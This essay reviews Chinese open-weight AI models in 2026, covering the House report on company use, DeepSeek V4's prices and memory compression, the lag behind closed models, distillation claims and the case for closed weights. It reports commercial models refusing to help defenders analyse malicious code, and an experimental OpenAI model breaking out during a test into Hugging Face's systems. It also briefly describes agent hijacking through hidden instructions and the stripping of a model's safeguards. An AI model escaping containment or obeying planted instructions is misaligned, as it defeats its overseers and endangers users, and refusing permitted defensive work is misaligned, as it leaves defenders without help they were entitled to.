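In November 2025 Chen reported on an attempt to change those habits. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, had made a version of R1 that was 55% smaller and, it said, free of Chinese censorship. The company used tensor networks, a method from quantum physics that replaces large tables of numbers with networks of smaller ones. It tested the smaller model on about 25 questions about topics Chinese models avoid, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers.

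That is too small a test to show that the censorship is gone. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, told Chen that Chinese censorship affects every stage of a model's development, starting with data collection. A model can answer a direct question about Tiananmen and still give a slanted account of Taiwan. This hardly matters to a company that wants a customer-service assistant, but a school or a newspaper would need to do much more testing.

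### The forecast at the end of 2026

Cursor, a popular coding tool from the American company Anysphere, closely fits Chen's forecast. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned of Moonshot's role only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

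Airbnb fits Chen's forecast less well, because its use of Chinese models was already under way and public when she made it. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap". By November 2026, though, Airbnb's use was large. One customised Qwen model was handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another was summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls.

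DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. A July CNBC story quoted by Slashdot names Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy as promoting the use of Chinese models to save money.

Chen was right that more American products would use Chinese models, but less right that they would do so "quietly", since lower costs gave some executives a reason to boast. It is still unknown how many Silicon Valley apps use these models. Congressional investigators chose Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash because they already had reason to look at those companies, and OpenRouter's users are spread around the world, so neither source provides a count for Silicon Valley.

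### The House report

The figures for the three companies come from an investigation by two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. In their November 20 report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

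DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This evidence doesn't fit the comparison well. Also, if a developer changed the terms for later versions, a company could lose access to new releases and fall behind, but the models it had already downloaded would keep working because nobody could switch them off.

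The committees' concern about hidden origins is more convincing. Developers can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products, so a buyer may not know where it came from. Composer 2 shows that this can happen with a major product. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a piece of software. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported that the Trump administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

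Some of the security objections concern what a model does for the company using it:

- **Data.** The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American servers.
- **Insecure code.** They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. If so, the effects of censorship can reach programmers who never ask a political question.
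- **Hijacking.** The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that Chinese models were 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the AI agent that reads it obeys them. This is a serious problem for an agent that can send money or change files, and a smaller one for a model that only summarises calls.

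The report's most alarming evidence is about hackers. According to the committees, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. The removal lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of such a model, but it has little to do with whether DoorDash should use a Chinese model, because hackers can download the weights either way.

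The committees also examined military contracts, including a tender for a Chinese army training centre that required DeepSeek. An army's use of a free model doesn't make the copy on an American server more dangerous.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to help build American open-weight models, since they found that the best-ranked one came tenth, behind six Chinese models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. These experts have an obvious interest in the matter, but a ban would raise costs where the alternatives are more expensive or worse. Contractors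 would also find it hard to comply without the bill of materials, because they can't remove a Chinese model they don't know they have bought.

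## DeepSeek V4 and the Western case for closed models, April to December 2026

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1, on April 24, 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash has 284 billion, and both came out under the MIT licence, like R1. The reaction was much calmer than it had been to R1. In "Three reasons why DeepSeek's new model matters", published that month, Chen argued that V4 was still important because it was cheap for an open model of its quality, handled very long texts efficiently, and ran on Chinese chips.

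### Price

V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch. By mid-July Fortune (2026) gave the price as $0.87, exactly a quarter of that. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, compared the new price with those of three rivals:

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Open | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Open | $3.48 |
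| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |

Fable costs about 57 times as much as V4-Pro, but it is a much stronger model. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, made a fairer comparison. It looked for an American model of similar ability and price and found only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. On tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Those figures use launch prices. If DeepSeek cut its input prices as sharply as its output prices, V4-Pro would be about 65% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini even on the benchmark where it compared worst on cost.

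DeepSeek had told customers that a shortage of computing power was limiting V4-Pro's service, and that the price should fall significantly once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of the year. The price had already fallen by mid-July, so those systems probably don't fully explain the drop.

Chen's point about price applies better to DeepSeek than to Chinese models in general. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that DeepSeek priced R1 as a cheaper substitute for American models, but Moonshot did not price K3 that way.

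### Compressing older text

Most language models store two lists of numbers, a key $k$ and a value $v$, for every token they have read. To write the next token, the model compares a query $q$ with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. After a million tokens, the model has to keep a million pairs in memory and read them for every new token, which makes long documents slow and expensive to process.

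*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways V4 shortens the list. Some layers merge every $m$ neighbouring entries into one, then use only the merged entries that look most relevant. With $m = 4$, for example, a million entries become 250,000 before selection. Other layers merge much longer stretches but use all the results. The model also keeps a small window of recent text uncompressed, since the latest words usually matter most.

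DeepSeek estimates that when processing a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing per new token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor V3.2 needed. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computing and 7% of the memory. The savings are smaller for short texts, where there is little to compress. V4-Pro probably needs more computing than V3.2 to answer a short question, because it uses 49 billion weights for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2.

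People running agents gain most, because agents repeatedly reread the same long instructions and code. At launch, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens for V4-Pro, but about 1.5 cents per million if the model had already processed and stored them. Smaller stored entries help DeepSeek afford this discount.

Compression can lose details, though. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks for long texts. A Chinese programming blogger, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), found that V4 rarely invented things when it reread a large project, but sometimes forgot a requirement. In September DeepSeek compressed the stored entries further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

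### Huawei runs it, but Nvidia probably trained it

Huawei confirmed on the day of the release that its Ascend systems would support V4. This shows that Chinese hardware can handle inference, which is easier than training because an operator can serve each request on one cluster and resend it if a machine fails. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one faulty chip can stop them all.

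Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua University told Chen that V4's training probably still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk came to the same conclusion. It also cites a 36Kr report that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, and that moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei helped delay V4.

It is less clear which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), fellow Chris McGuire notes that DeepSeek named its training chips for V3 but not for V4. US officials have said that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek as stuck with the older Hopper generation. Neither account comes with public evidence.

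DeepSeek made it easier to leave Nvidia later by writing some of V4's low-level code in TileLang instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Engineers can compile TileLang for different makers' chips. But Huawei planned to ship only 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American production after adjusting for quality.

LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, is a better example than V4 of training on Chinese chips. Like V4, it has 1.6 trillion weights, and Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese processors. According to Gordon, it performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies already depended less on Nvidia than V4 suggested.

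### Are Chinese models still well behind?

Chen's reporting questions three assumptions common in the West. The first is that Chinese models will stay well behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Chen had predicted in January that the lag would shrink "from months to weeks".

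V4 did not get there. DeepSeek called it the best open model and said that its reasoning trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. CAISI put the overall lag at about eight months. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions, and estimated an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each question:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

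By this measure V4-Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as models only two months old. The difference comes mostly from harder or less familiar tests. V4-Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, at 96% each, but scored 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but its figure is the better guide to V4 because it chose its tests in advance and developers cannot train for tests they have never seen.

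This also explains why the gap in scores can be small even when the lag is long. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models.

Kimi K3 came much closer to fulfilling Chen's forecast. Moonshot released it on July 16, about five weeks after Fable 5 became publicly available. In front-end coding tests by Arena, a company that ranks models, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time. This happened sooner than many people had expected. According to Gordon, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had thought it would take at least another six months. Shen reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts now put the gap at "a matter of weeks".

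That was true of front-end coding but not of everything. Moonshot AI itself said in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 was further behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

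Broader comparisons still measure the lag in months:

- **May.** Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January. Their organisation, Epoch AI, had found three months in October 2025.
- **September.** A Mozilla report put the best Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
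- **December.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to match earlier closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177.

Chen's forecast was therefore right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed. The gap of 93 days is about 13 weeks, which most people would call three months. That is still much shorter than the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has found between Chinese and American models since 2023.

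Kimi K3.1 Pro's results also depend a lot on the agent program used to run it. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, it scored 92.1% with one agent program and 84.9% with another. Fable 5 scored about 96% with both. A company that switches from Fable to Kimi but keeps its old agent program may lose more accuracy than it would expect from the headline scores.

McGuire raises a different problem with measuring the lag in months. If American companies are using AI to speed up their own research, a three-month lag could represent a larger difference in ability than it used to, so a shorter lag does not prove that the gap in ability has shrunk as much.

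### Are they copies?

The second assumption is that Chinese companies keep up by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, though Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes all the accounts and exchanges to the company.

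On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Moonshot instead denied using American models to train K3, Egypt Independent (2026) reported.

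The officials are right that the technique is standard. DeepSeek used it inside V4, training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding and then distilling them into one model. For each piece of text $x$, the combined model $\pi$ learns to reduce its difference from a specialist $\pi_E$ over possible next tokens $y$:

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x)}$$

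This method needs the specialist's probability for every possible next token. Claude's API returns only the text that Claude writes, so a company distilling Claude gets much less information from each answer. American companies also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. The fact that distillation is common also does not excuse the use of fake accounts.

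If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 33 trillion used in V4-Pro's main training. Distillation could still have mattered, because good examples help far more than ordinary web text late in training, as the small versions of R1 showed.

K3 is harder to explain as a copy. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks, which was enough time to learn from its answers late in training but hardly enough to train a model of K3's size from scratch. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. DeepSeek also could not have learned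 how to compress V4's memory from Claude's answers, which don't show how Claude works inside.

Distillation probably saved some Chinese companies time and money, and stopping it might lengthen the lag. But it can't be the main explanation for the performance of models that sometimes beat the ones they supposedly copy.

### Should the best models stay closed?

The third assumption is that companies should keep their best models closed. One argument for this is that a closed model's developer can recover the cost of research and training through the price it charges. A company that runs downloaded weights pays only for "GPUs and energy", as Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin told Gordon. If a much cheaper open model arrives three months later, the closed developer has only those three months to charge a premium, and investors may decline to fund its next model. Open developers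 could suffer too if there were fewer strong closed models to learn from.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) take this threat to profits seriously in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They write that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Yet that revenue shows customers were still paying for the best model long after R1. Moonshot's experience also suggests that open weights do not have to destroy prices. The company announced in advance that it would publish K3's weights, charged $15 per million tokens, and still had to stop taking new subscribers within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

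The cost argument is a good reason for Anthropic to keep Claude closed, but customers have a reason to agree only if cheap competition reduces investment in research.

Misuse is the stronger argument for closed models. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail. None of this works once the weights are public, because anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away and the developer cannot recall the copies.

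In joint British and American tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that the testers requested. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this does not prove that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, but the testers had switched off their safeguards. Ordinary criminals cannot do that, so they may get more help from K3 than from a closed model that is better at hacking.

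Defenders also need models that will analyse malicious code. During a security test in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall (2026) reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the code. The company then used a Chinese open-weight model. The incident is also awkward for advocates of closed models because the OpenAI model that caused it did not have public weights.

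Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would not keep comparable models from criminals elsewhere. That is a good objection to the idea that keeping models closed can prevent misuse, but doing so can still delay misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026). For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the lag to find and fix weaknesses, if closed models will help them.

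The misuse argument is strong for the few most capable models, especially those good at hacking, but weaker for a model no better than those anyone can already download. If open models' lag keeps shrinking, keeping the best models closed will delay misuse for less time.

### Who can run Kimi K3?

Few people can run K3, though supporters of open weights often say that anyone can run the models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs about ten of them just to load. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 groups of specialised weights, known as experts. This saves computing but not memory, since the next token may need a different 16. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips.

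According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot made K3 so large because it thinks that most open models have stayed near one trillion weights and would fall further behind the best closed models if they did not grow. The open models that come closest to the best closed ones are therefore likely to be the ones that the fewest people can run.

K3 is so large that most users will need a hosting company, which makes its licence more important. A restriction on hosts would affect almost everyone, whereas users of a small model could get around it by running the model themselves. DeepSeek's MIT licence for V4 lets anyone offer the model as a service. Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 was less generous, requiring the largest products built on the model to credit it.

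Publishing K3's weights still helps people who will never own 64 chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights would let Moonshot benefit from computing capacity other companies had already built. Customers can choose among hosts, and a government can run K3 in its own data centre without depending on Moonshot. Someone with a single server would do better with V4-Flash, which is about a tenth of the size.
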